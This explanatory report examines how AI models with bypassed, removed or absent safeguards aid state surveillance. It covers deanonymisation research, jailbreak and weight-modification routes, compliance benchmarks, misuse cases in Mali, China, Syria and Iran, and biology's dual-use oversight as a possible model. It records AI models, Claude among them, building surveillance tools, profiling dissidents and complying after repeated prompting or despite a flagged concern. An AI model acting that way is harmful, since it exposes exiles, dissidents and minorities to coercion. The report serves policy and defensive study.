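# Governing research on how AI models without safeguards aid surveillance and coercion

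## What is being studied, and why is publishing it a problem?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, translate messages, summarise thousands of posts and search the web for traces of a person. These abilities are useful to organisations that watch people, so the companies that make the models add safeguards, such as training them to refuse some requests and monitoring accounts for abuse. In a small body of research, academic computer scientists, security firms and the AI companies themselves examine what *unsafeguarded models* will do for a government, a police force or a company. These models help with harmful requests because someone bypassed or removed their safeguards, or because nobody added any.

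For example, in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They turned each user's posts into a short profile, removed names, handles and personal web addresses, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify the person. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and offered no name for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, for work that could take a human investigator hours. The sample makes the method look more effective than it is, since people who link to their LinkedIn page are not hiding, and the researchers say that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify.

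An exile who criticises the government back home under a pseudonym could learn from this paper that a former employer, a city and a hobby, mentioned months apart, may be enough to identify someone, and that every further detail raises the odds. *Transnational repression*, a state's intimidation or silencing of exiles and diaspora communities abroad, depends on knowing who the critics are. An officer in that state's security service can learn from the same pages that the method works on ordinary prose, what it costs per person, how often it is wrong and which step contributes most. Lermen and colleagues themselves list the surveillance of dissidents, journalists and activists among the likely uses.

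### Three routes to an unsafeguarded model

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should have blocked. Anyone with an account can try one. Well-known jailbreaks become less effective over time, and Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, found that ChatGPT frequently refused the stock phrases that circulate online. But sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The model stays on the company's servers, however, so staff can notice the activity and close the attacker's account.

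Some surveillance work needs no jailbreak because no safeguard applies to the requests it involves. The deanonymisation method, for example, consists of summarising, searching and ranking, each of which looks like ordinary use. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic that model providers could detect the method.

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights, the numbers that training produces, are public, so anyone can download it, run it privately and modify it. Users can then undo the training that taught it to refuse requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates this as much easier than defeating a closed model's safeguards. It adds that many users will lack the skill or the incentive, but that highly motivated malicious actors are a concern. Users now need less skill because they can download models that others have already modified. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models*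 (2026) counted 3,471 original models without safeguards that were shared between January 2024 and March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Other users repackaged each of them 2.4 times on average, often in compressed forms that run on consumer hardware, so copies survive when the site removes the original. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the spread of such risks as irreversible once a developer has released the weights.

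This route is open to almost anyone, and it particularly appeals to states because no outside company sees what the model does. Open-weight models are somewhat less capable, though in late 2025 they trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year. The gap may matter little for surveillance. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes abuse of the company's own Claude models, includes several state-linked surveillance operations, none of which used its most capable systems. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, describes actors who switched to open models once the company's safeguards or bans became too much trouble.

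A *helpful-only model* is a version of an AI model that its maker has trained to follow instructions without refusing, and usually keeps inside the company. Evaluators want it because refusals can hide what a model can do. Employees, executives and sometimes outside testers under contract have access to it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers often get limited access and only days to work. It also acknowledges that a malicious tester could use such a model for a cyberattack. Few people have this access, but they include the company's own leaders, and the system they use may be stronger than any the public can buy.

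Governments can also bargain over safeguards as customers. Hussain and Vincent cite OpenAI's 2026 agreement to supply models to the US Department of War for classified use. Under the agreement, the company relies on contract terms and cloud-only deployment to rule out mass domestic surveillance. This limits misuse only as far as the company can see what its customer does and is willing to enforce the contract.

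### The powerful actor

Hussain and Vincent point out that safety tests for AI models mostly concern crimes by fraudsters, hackers or terrorists. The research here concerns a *powerful actor*, meaning a state body, its contractor, a large company or a company's leadership, with the means to surveil or coerce many people.

Such an actor has money and staff, and could do much of this work without AI. AI mainly saves it money and effort. Klein told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but has not fundamentally changed whom governments target. The advantage in staff is shrinking, because one person with a capable model can now do what used to take a team. According to Anthropic, a single consultant did the engineering for a surveillance platform in Mali that covers about 25 million SIM cards.

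A lone criminal with the same model could not have built that system, because he would not have had the data. The consultant was working for a state intelligence service, and the platform drew on all three national mobile operators and on state registries. AI does not give everyone access to such data, nor does it give them legal authority. A security service can summon people, detain them and pressure relatives who still live in the country, and it may be able to loosen the rules that bind it. The Malian platform skipped the check for a court order when it compiled a dossier on a phone number. A security service can put a name and address straight into a case file, while a criminal would still have to take risks to act on them.

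Powerful actors also differ in how much they could gain from a chatbot's help. Hussain and Vincent doubt that a skilled surveillance engineer would be stuck without it, but think a state with limited technical capacity could gain a meaningful advantage. A published finding may therefore be valuable to a small intelligence agency even if it is worthless to a large one.

Unlike criminals, governments and large AI companies may also have power over the research itself, which directly affects how it should be governed. A government may fund the university where the study takes place, appoint the regulator that approves it, or classify the result. A large AI company may decide which outsiders can test its models and on what terms.

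### Three kinds of study

Compliance tests take fewer resources than the other kinds of study. Researchers send a model a set of harmful requests and measure the share it substantially fulfils, called the *compliance rate*. In the spring of 2026, Hussain and Vincent put 110 surveillance requests to ChatGPT's public website, half in plain language and half as jailbreaks. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance on 33 of the 55 plain requests at the first attempt and on 40 of the 55 jailbreaks. Such a test can establish that a safeguard fails on a given product at a given time, but not how often it fails in general, because the researchers developed their requests by trial and error against the same system. They state explicitly that such rates describe only the set of prompts. The difference between 33 and 40 also does not measure the effect of jailbreaking, because the plain requests and the jailbreaks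 cover different scenarios.

A bigger problem is that a model may comply without giving useful help. Its answer may be nonsense, or something any technical manual contains. Hussain and Vincent accept that much of what they obtained is probably scattered across other sources. They argue that the danger comes from a chatbot combining the pieces and adapting them to the user's situation in one conversation. That is plausible, but their study did not test it because they did not compare ChatGPT with an ordinary web search.

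Testing it would mean measuring *uplift*, which is how much more an actor can do with the model than with the actor's other means. Lermen and colleagues come closer to measuring this. They compared their AI method for linking Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles with an adaptation of an older statistical technique, first used to identify people in a set of anonymous Netflix ratings. When both methods were set so that 99% of their guesses were right, the older technique found 0.1% of the true matches and the AI method found 45.1%. This is strong evidence that the AI method improves on earlier automated methods, at least for people who leave this much information about themselves.

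An uplift study is weaker evidence about any particular security service, because the baseline changes with the actor. A ministry that can order a domestic website to name an account holder gains little from an AI agent that guesses the name. If the account holder is an exile posting on a foreign website, the order has no force, and the agent may supply the name. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the models that AI companies use internally, where the added risk depends on how far a model exceeds what people can already get. No single uplift figure can hold for every reader of a paper, and a study that leaves out the actor's existing data and powers may overstate or understate the model's contribution.

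Reports on real misuse describe people whom a company has caught. These reports can establish that state-linked operators use these models and for which parts of the job, which no laboratory test can show. They are poor evidence of how common the practice is. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found rather than typical ones, and in several of them it could not confirm what happened to the targets afterwards. It also judges uplift, meaning how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, by speed, scale and depth. But investigators cannot observe how the same operation would have gone without AI.

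Company reports are also incomplete, because a provider sees only its own platform. An operator who runs a modified open-weight model on private machines never appears in its records. In the Malian case, Anthropic closed the consultant's account, which ended the use of Claude for design work, but the finished platform kept running with local models.

### Information hazards and the two decisions

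Surveillance technology is *dual-use*, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Facial recognition unlocks phones and has helped identify fallen soldiers, but governments have also used it to suppress political opposition. Research on misuse has the same problem, because a true and careful finding can serve either end.

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of his subtypes apply here. A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as working code or the exact wording of a jailbreak. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, or just a demonstration that something is possible, which may be all a well-prepared developer needs. An *attention hazard* comes from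 pointing to information that is already public. An adversary has many options to search through, and a paper that singles out a potent one shortens the search.

Lermen and colleagues offer a common defence of publication, arguing that its benefits outweigh the added risk because the capabilities are already widely available. The attention hazard complicates this defence because, on Bostrom's account, availability reduces the risk without removing it. Yet he warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, since an adversary who discovers that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is worth having. His paper catalogues possible harms and expressly leaves aside how common they are and how they compare with the benefits of openness, so it can help a researcher to see a risk but gives no rule for deciding whether to take it.

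Bostrom's *enemy hazard* is the risk that an enemy grows stronger by obtaining information. His standard example is national security, where it is clear enough who the enemy is. In research on state surveillance, the answer depends on who is judging. An exile sees the security service as the enemy, while the service may see a hazard in a paper that teaches dissidents to hide their activity. Bostrom allows for this when he remarks that information that helps the police make an arrest is hazardous from the criminal's point of view. Anyone who proposes to restrict hazardous findings in this field therefore has to say whose safety the restriction protects.

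Researchers face the dilemma when they decide whether to do a study, and again when they decide whether to publish it. The work can cause harm even if nobody publishes it, because it may unmask real people or leave behind a tool that someone can steal or demand. Lermen and colleagues obtained approval from the ethics board of their university, ETH Zurich, and did not try to unmask truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit users. They did run their agent on partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists, and it appeared to identify nine of them. They pointed out that an earlier paper had already done something similar. Declining such work can also cause harm, since people at risk would go on trusting a protection that no longer works.

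The other decision is what to disclose, and to whom. Lermen and colleagues published their results and an outline of their method, but withheld the agent, the exact prompts, the code and the data. Hussain and Vincent summarised some harmful answers instead of printing them in full. Researchers can also use *coordinated disclosure*, in which they tell those who can reduce a danger before they tell the public, usually with a deadline.

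Other fields have faced these decisions for longer, and this report returns to three of their precedents. Biology has special oversight for *dual-use research of concern* (DURC), which is life-science research that reviewers judge could be directly misused with serious consequences. The dispute over *gain-of-function* research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, is mainly about whether scientists should make pathogens more transmissible or deadly in order to study them. In *publication review*, a board or agency examines a finding before it becomes public and can control or influence its release, which is awkward if the agency belongs to a government that could itself use the finding.

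## What has the research found so far?

Researchers have tested whether AI models will help with surveillance and repression when a user asks, and AI companies have described customers they caught using models for such work. Both kinds of evidence suggest that a model that refuses an openly repressive request will often do the same work when the request is presented as ordinary programming, translation or summarising. There is much less evidence on how much this help adds to what a security service could already do.

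### Tests of compliance

Hussain and Vincent based their 110 requests to ChatGPT on published accounts of real surveillance systems. One was China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which reportedly links people's identity cards to their physical characteristics and monitors for behaviour that the authorities treat as a sign of unrest. The requests fell into seven categories, from camera networks to guesses about a person's health or politics. The researchers sent each request through the public website in a new session without logging in, so any visitor could have received such answers for free.

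ChatGPT gave substantive help with 12 of the 15 requests about physical infrastructure and 11 of the 12 that combined several kinds of surveillance, but only 8 of the 18 about disinformation and censorship. Hussain and Vincent infer that the model does not detect how risk adds up when a user combines capabilities that look innocent separately. Twelve requests are weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since some of them asked how a repressive government might operate, which a journalist or student might also want to know. The infrastructure result is easier to explain, because transport companies and city authorities plan camera networks for lawful reasons and ChatGPT could not identify who was asking.

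ChatGPT refused 22 of the 55 plain requests. When Hussain and Vincent sent those 22 again with a fixed jailbreak text in front, it complied with 8, raising the total for plain requests from 33 to 41. Some of the increase may come from the second attempt itself, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time and the researchers did not repeat the requests without the jailbreak. Some refusals also included the kind of help ChatGPT had declined to give. In response to one request about protests, it declined to help suppress dissidents and then described how a government would find the organisers and predict where people might gather.

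One person labelled every answer as compliant or not. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, graded the same answers and agreed with the human on between 84.5% and 95.5% of them, depending on the model and its instructions. The researchers added GPT-5 as a second grader because Claude had also helped write the jailbreaks. The agreement suggests the labels are consistent, but it does not show that anyone could build a working system from the answers.

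Two automated classifiers from earlier research give some idea of how detailed the answers were. HarmBench classified 61.5% of the answers as unambiguous instances of what the user requested, slightly fewer than the 66.4% that the human labelled compliant. StrongREJECT, which scores refusals at zero and gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, produced an average of only 38 out of 100. If the refusals contributed nothing to that average, the answers that the human labelled compliant averaged about 57, so many of them were probably of middling quality. Nobody can repeat the test on the same system, because OpenAI does not disclose which version of the model its public website uses.

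*SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested more models on a wider range of political harms. Its 585 prompts, 98 of them about surveillance, cover seven categories, including propaganda and war crimes, and refer to 34 countries. Some are modelled on historical regimes, such as the East German Stasi and its networks of informers. By HarmBench's count, Claude Sonnet 4 complied with 6% of the surveillance prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash with 10% and GPT-4o with 16%. Rates for the five open-weight models ranged from 22% for an early DeepSeek chat model to 36% for Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen complied with surveillance prompts more often than with prompts in any other category. All of these models are now old and most of the open ones are small, so the exact rates are poor evidence about current systems.

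By the same classifier's count, ChatGPT complied with 57.4% of Hussain and Vincent's plain requests, more than three times GPT-4o's rate in the study by Pandey and colleagues. The two studies used different versions of OpenAI's models, and Hussain and Vincent used the consumer website. The requests also differed. Pandey and colleagues removed any that could plausibly be innocent, so that graders would be sure of the harm, while Hussain and Vincent kept requests that look like routine technical work. A surveillance contractor has good reason to make requests look routine, so a benchmark that leaves out such requests will probably make models look safer than they are in practice.

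### Open requests and disguised ones

*The Dictatorship Eval* (2026), by the Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall, directly tested the effect of disguising a request. Hall wrote 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of historical authoritarian governments. Some involve a government that wants to repress its critics, and others involve a company that wants to do the same or to hide safety problems from inspectors. The scenarios have six levels of difficulty. At the first, the user states the request openly. At other levels, the user phrases it euphemistically, spreads it over several turns of conversation or places it in a document. At the sixth, the user asks for a small, routine change to a program, and the surrounding code makes the program's authoritarian purpose clear.

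Hall ran the scenarios on five models in March 2026. AI judges rated each answer out of five, and no model judged its own answers. A rating of four or more counted as resistance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. When the request developed over several turns, Claude and GPT-5.4 resisted every time, but Grok's resistance fell sharply and DeepSeek complied with everything. GPT-5.4 also resisted every request in a document, while Claude did somewhat worse on those.

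At the sixth level, the differences between the models almost disappeared because all five complied nearly every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. Claude Opus 4.6 added a logging feature to a system that gave worse answers to users a company had identified as its critics. In one of the rare refusals, the same Claude model declined to improve code for identifying political dissidents and disrupting their activities.

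Hall concludes that current models cannot evaluate the systems to which they contribute. That explains many of the results, but probably not all of them. In at least one case, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged a significant concern about the code but made the change anyway, treating the small task as acceptable despite recognising the problem. Companies would need to improve a model's judgement about code if it misses the context, and give it a clearer rule about when to stop if it recognises the context but carries on.

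There is also a reasonable case for letting models comply with some of these requests. Hall points out that a request to score how citizens engage with a government could be part of ordinary public administration or of repression, and that the model often cannot tell which. Some people would rather leave that judgement to elected governments and courts than to a private company's product. Hall's score counts only resistance, so a model that refused everything would rank highest. When he published the results, he had not yet compared the AI judges with human ones.

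Companies have started to use the test. According to Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, Anthropic used it both to train and to evaluate Claude Opus 4.8, which did better than its predecessors. Training on the test makes later scores harder to interpret, because a model can learn to refuse familiar scenarios without getting better at recognising new ones. Hall had put the scenarios online, but has since called for secret ones that developers cannot train on.

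By July 2026 the test's public leaderboard used 103 scenarios that Hall's team had held back, at nine levels of difficulty. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post that copied the leaderboard that month, gives resistance rates of 91.3% for Claude Fable 5, 85.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 66% for Grok 4.5, 53.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and zero for Llama 4 Maverick. The post also reports that Llama refused every direct request, which contradicts its score of zero, so the post's figures need some caution. Because the scenarios had changed, the results can't be compared directly with those from March. Even so, the differences between models are too large for small errors to explain.

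Developers also run private tests. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety document released with the model, Anthropic mentions a set of multi-turn tracking and surveillance tests that it had updated to match new forms of abuse. Anthropic describes the model's overall performance as comparable to that of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Someone who is free to choose a model can use the most permissive one that can do the job, so that model's score matters more than the average. A high score for Claude or GPT protects people only from users who need that model or would find it inconvenient to switch.

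### Models without their safeguards

The compliance rates above are for models as their makers released them. Pandey and colleagues also attacked the five open-weight models in several ways. The most effective attack, altering the weights, raised compliance above 90% for nearly all of the models and categories, so the original differences between the models hardly mattered.

The researchers then tried to trace 70 harmful answers from a modified version of Llama 3.1 8B back to the training examples responsible, using a statistical method that estimates how much each example contributes to a given answer. The most influential example was about how to start a conspiracy movement, and several others described ordinary crimes. If this holds for other models, refusals weaken together across subjects, and someone who removes them to write about fraud or drugs may also produce a model that will help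 with political repression. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one small model.

The supply of models without safeguards has grown quickly. 10a Labs found that people uploaded about 89 original ones per month until an automated tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 per month over the next four and a half months. The tool removes safeguards with a single command, a job that previously required knowledge of a model's internal workings. Distribution is more concentrated than production, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies on Hugging Face. Of all the modified models, 57% derived from Western models and 38% from Chinese ones, and 10a Labs could not identify the origin of 4%.

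10a Labs also looked for programs built on these models and found 1,643 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, followed by cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs at 16% each. Surveillance is not among the main categories, but a document-sorting program could be useful to a surveillance office or a law firm, and its public description will rarely show who uses it.

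These figures are therefore better evidence of how easy the models are to obtain than of what anyone does with them. 10a Labs used an AI classifier to do the sorting and did not check its accuracy against human judgements. The count also excludes private installations, where a security service would be most likely to run a model. Removing safeguards does not guarantee that a model will comply with every request or be capable. 10a Labs cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Models in its own data most commonly have between three and eight billion parameters, which makes them suitable for a laptop but far smaller than the leading systems.

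### Surveillance operations that companies have found

The surveillance chapter of Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers operations that the company disrupted between January and July of that year. Four of them used the same model in quite different ways.

A consultant in Mali, probably an independent contractor in the capital, Bamako, used Claude in place of a software team to design and write Lakana 360, a platform for the state intelligence service, the Agence Nationale de la Sécurité d'État. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can recognise people by voice when they change SIM cards. Anthropic reports no refusals in this case. It is certain that the intelligence service was the customer, but not who the consultant was. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented detentions and abductions by Malian security services, but Anthropic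 does not connect any of them to the platform.

The local model that kept Lakana 360 running after the ban writes the platform's dossiers, which Claude never did. Of the four operations, this is the only one that Anthropic describes as running on local models.

A Chinese operation used Claude to do the work of a team of analysts. One operator ran four lines of work in parallel, giving Claude material in several languages and receiving dossiers in Chinese. The subjects included Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist organisations and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government bans. Some were private citizens, including a college teacher. Each dossier had a section for anything the authorities could use as leverage over the person. The operator also gathered floor plans of religious buildings.

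Anthropic again reports no refusals. It believes that the accounts belonged to an operation aligned with the Chinese government, but does not state how confident it is. Its main evidence is that the targets closely matched the priorities of the state bodies that manage religion, and that one user claimed to be an information security officer for the Chinese state. In the chapter's introduction, the company writes that a unit of many teams had shrunk to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. Its detailed account of the case is more cautious, describing one person doing the work of a team without stating how many people did that work before.

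The operation against Uyghurs in Syria targeted members of Uyghur armed units that had recently joined the new Syrian army, and people who might have access to them. The operators used other software to copy messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude then helped turn these messages into profiles of people who might be open to recruitment because they were short of money, disillusioned or separated from their families. The operators singled out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. Those relatives give the operators leverage only if China's domestic security services cooperate.

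The operators did not need to speak Arabic for any of this, because Claude wrote the approaches in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and advised on how convincing the deception was. The operators offered to pay for reports on the armed units, and Anthropic suspects that they meant to pass the results to a case officer. It does not report that anyone accepted the offer. Claude refused several of the most serious requests, including help with covert interrogation and with creating fake identities on a large scale.

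Anthropic has low confidence in its judgment that the operators were contractors for Chinese state security and not officers of the service. It does not express the same doubt about whether the operation served the Chinese government.

Anthropic's attribution is firmest in Iran, where it has high confidence that two units were associated with paramilitary and domestic security bodies, and it banned 16 accounts. One unit, which claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. It also had Claude build the web interface for Arman, a central case-management system that holds a person's national identity number, beliefs and criminal record. The second unit, based in Qom, used Claude to write a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but secretly collected social media users' identities.

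Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but accepted many of their requests for surveillance software. Hall found a similar pattern in his tests. Refusals depended on how clearly the user stated the purpose, but much of the practical value came from software whose purpose the model did not detect or did not act on. In another Iranian case, involving malware aimed at people inside Iran, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but was less consistent with the smaller tasks that made up the same project.

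Repeated prompting has overcome refusals in real use as well as in experiments. A user whom Anthropic links to a Chinese police academy asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused, but after further prompting it named ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. A related state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents abroad and wrote its own manual on using AI for this work. Anthropic acknowledges that in one of the linked cases its model complied over many sessions without intervention.

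Account bans disrupt some of these operations more than others. The religious-affairs desk and the operation in Syria needed a model every day, so losing Claude would have interrupted their work at least until they found another. The Iranian browser extension is ordinary software that was already in use, so a ban would stop its developers from using Claude to improve it but would not remove it from anyone's computer.

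OpenAI reported a similar case, which it called "Peer Review", more than a year earlier, in February 2025. Accounts that it attributed to China had used ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool. According to Hussain and Vincent, the operators designed the tool to find human rights demonstrations and pass the results to the Chinese authorities. They also used ChatGPT to write sales material and to analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur protests. OpenAI banned the accounts, but Hussain and Vincent note that little information is available on whether the company's automated safeguards helped catch them.

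Outsiders can rarely check such reports, because only the company can read the conversations. One of Anthropic's cases has some independent support. In June 2026 it banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. S2T was building a platform to locate social media users in Iran and the Gulf and sort them by political loyalty. The platform's features closely matched those in an S2T brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories found in leaked Colombian military files and described in 2023. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that its later stages had reached real targets.

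### From compliance to uplift

A compliance rate can overstate uplift, because much of the help may be available elsewhere. The Iranian cases show that it can also understate uplift, because a model may refuse most requests that mention repression and still write the one piece of software that an operation lacks. The rate also counts every request equally, although a paragraph of general advice and a working program differ greatly in usefulness. It usually describes a single attempt, while a real operator can keep trying.

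Tests of capability, such as the deanonymisation experiments by Lermen and colleagues, provide more relevant evidence. Anthropic researchers have built simulated intelligence tasks, such as locating people from fragments of information, and report that models are consistently improving at them. Neither set of results shows how much a particular agency would gain.

The misuse reports describe state-linked operators who chose these models and, in several cases, kept using them for weeks or longer, so they presumably found them useful. The most plausible benefit is that the models reduce the need for labour and specialist skills. In the Syrian operation, for example, a person who knew no Arabic ran a covert conversation in the local dialect. But a large security service could assign an Arabic speaker, and a government with enough money could buy a platform from a company such as S2T. This fits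 Hussain and Vincent's view that states with limited capacity have the most to gain. None of these reports can show whether cheaper surveillance leads to more repression.

The misuse reports are also selective, because each AI company sees only its own platform and decides which investigations to publish. It has more reason to publicise successful bans than to describe abuse that it missed for a long time, although Anthropic does admit to some failures. Companies can partly fill the gaps by sharing information. For example, a tip from OpenAI about returning offenders led Anthropic to a political influence campaign in Kenya.

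The published cases are also skewed towards certain governments. Most of the operators in Anthropic's surveillance chapter worked for or alongside the authorities in China and Iran. Anthropic bars users in unsupported regions, and it cited that rule as well as its ban on surveillance when it closed the Iranian accounts. None of the cases involves a government using a model under an agreement with the company. This does not mean that such customers behave better, because their work may take place in classified systems, and a company that found a problem there might be unable to publish it or unwilling to risk losing the contract.

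Misuse by the leaders of AI companies is an even larger gap in the research. The tests described here used public models or modified open ones, and the misuse reports cover outside customers. Hall acknowledges that his test cannot show what the head of an AI company or a powerful official could do with special access, and he expects such people will always be able to get around a model's safeguards.

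## How does biology decide which research needs oversight, and would the method carry over?

From 2012, the US government identified risky biological research by checking projects against two lists, one of organisms and one of effects an experiment might have on them. A project that matched both lists went to a committee, which worked out with the researchers how to do the work and publish it safely. Surveillance research has no good equivalent of the list of organisms. It could have a list of effects, but that list would cover so much harmless work that a committee would need another way to choose its cases.

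### From the Fink report to the 2024 policy

After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress required laboratories working with listed pathogens and toxins to register and their researchers to pass background checks. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), these laws covered how the materials were handled but gave no guidance on publishing the results.

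In 2004 a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink addressed how the knowledge itself could be misused. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) credits the Fink report with the most widely accepted definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is research that could reasonably lead to knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly divert to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The word "directly" narrows the definition considerably, since almost any biology could contribute to a weapon eventually. The government's 2024 definition made this limit more explicit by covering only findings that someone could misuse with little or no modification.

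The government followed the Fink report's advice in 2005 and set up an expert panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. Two years later the board proposed seven effects that should raise concern, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. The board's role at first included advising on particular experiments, but the government removed that role in 2012, after the dispute over two papers on H5N1 bird flu.

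The 2012 policy applied to federally funded projects that used one of 15 listed agents and toxins and might produce one of the seven effects. The list included Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. Federal agencies had to look for such projects among those they funded. In 2014 a second policy gave much of this work to universities and other institutions, whose investigators had to report possible cases to a review committee.

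Separate rules for potential pandemic pathogens followed in 2017. In May 2024 the government merged all three policies into one, with two categories of research. Category 1 was DURC, and Category 2 was research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, meaning those likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause moderate to severe disease.

### The rules in late 2026

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federally funded work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write new rules. Accounts differ on what this did to the 2024 policy. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the record of a workshop held that April, describes the policy as rescinded. NIH's *Implementation Update*, a notice from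 the main US funder of medical research, says the order called for existing policies to be revised or replaced.

The replacement took more than 14 months. The United States Government (2026) approved its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research on July 20, 2026. The new policy replaces those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It drops the list of agents and applies to any organism or toxin that can cause harm. The seven effects remain almost unchanged, and the project must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", which can include an information hazard.

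The earlier policies aimed to supervise risky research, whereas the new one bans federal funding for the most dangerous part of it. A project counts as dangerous gain-of-function research, and can't receive federal money, if it has a substantial risk of producing one of the effects with serious consequences. If it could produce such an effect but the risk isn't substantial, an independent national body has to examine it first.

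The new system is still starting up. Federal agencies had until October 18 to create the national body and until November 17 to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until January 16, 2027 to set up their own committees. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review process is in place.

### One project through review

Suppose a university microbiologist plans to grow the tuberculosis bacterium with a new drug to see how resistance develops. The 2012 policy would not have applied, because this bacterium was not among the 15 agents. Under the 2026 policy, any disease-causing organism counts, and resistance to a useful treatment is one of the seven effects.

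Before applying for federal money, the investigator must decide whether the project meets the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous research and confirm the decision in writing. If the project might meet the definition, the investigator and the university's review committee write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five members who know the science and have no stake in the project. A designated university official also certifies that the application is accurate.

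If the agency is considering funding the project, the investigator and the committee prepare a full assessment and a *risk-mitigation plan*. In the plan for the tuberculosis study, the researchers might commit to using a weakened strain instead of the ordinary one, restricting access to the laboratory and its data, and contacting a journal before they submit a paper. The national body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation to the agency.

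Once the project has funding, the university's committee checks at least once a year that the researchers are following the plan. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator must stop immediately and notify the committee and the agency within 24 hours. If this goes unrecognised or unreported, the investigator and the university can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for life-science grants for up to five years. The national body may also audit up to a quarter of the projects that investigators declared free of concern.

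Under the earlier policies, a risk-mitigation plan set out how researchers could do and communicate DURC safely, including what they would publish, when and to whom. The 2026 policy instead requires the plan to change the experiment so that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place. The older kind of plan is the better model for surveillance research, where it is usually more useful to ask how to do and report a study than whether to forbid a whole type of work.

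### How well it has worked

In 2017 the National Academies reported that several experts considered the DURC policy both too broad and too narrow. Much of the work with the 15 agents posed no special danger, while new technologies such as gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, could be worrying without involving any of those agents. Agencies had different requirements for when researchers should assess risks, and there was no common standard for weighing security against openness. The policy also did not apply to institutions without federal funding.

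Many scientists barely knew the rules existed. Tim Stearns, a biologist at Stanford University, told the National Academies that few colleagues in his own highly regarded department were familiar with DURC or the advisory board. Many assumed the rules were for people working on obviously dangerous problems. This is one scientist's impression, but it fits a 2008 study that found few scientists had thought about the dual-use potential of their work. A system that begins with self-assessment will miss many cases if investigators don't think the question applies to them.

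It is harder to tell whether review changed what scientists published. In 2015 and 2016, the journal *Nature* sought a technical assessment of six papers with dual-use concerns and rejected none over the risk. Perhaps none was dangerous enough to reject, or perhaps review at that stage comes too late to make much difference. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale in effect favoured the second explanation. He argued that journals lack the training to identify dual-use research of concern and that funders should identify it at the start.

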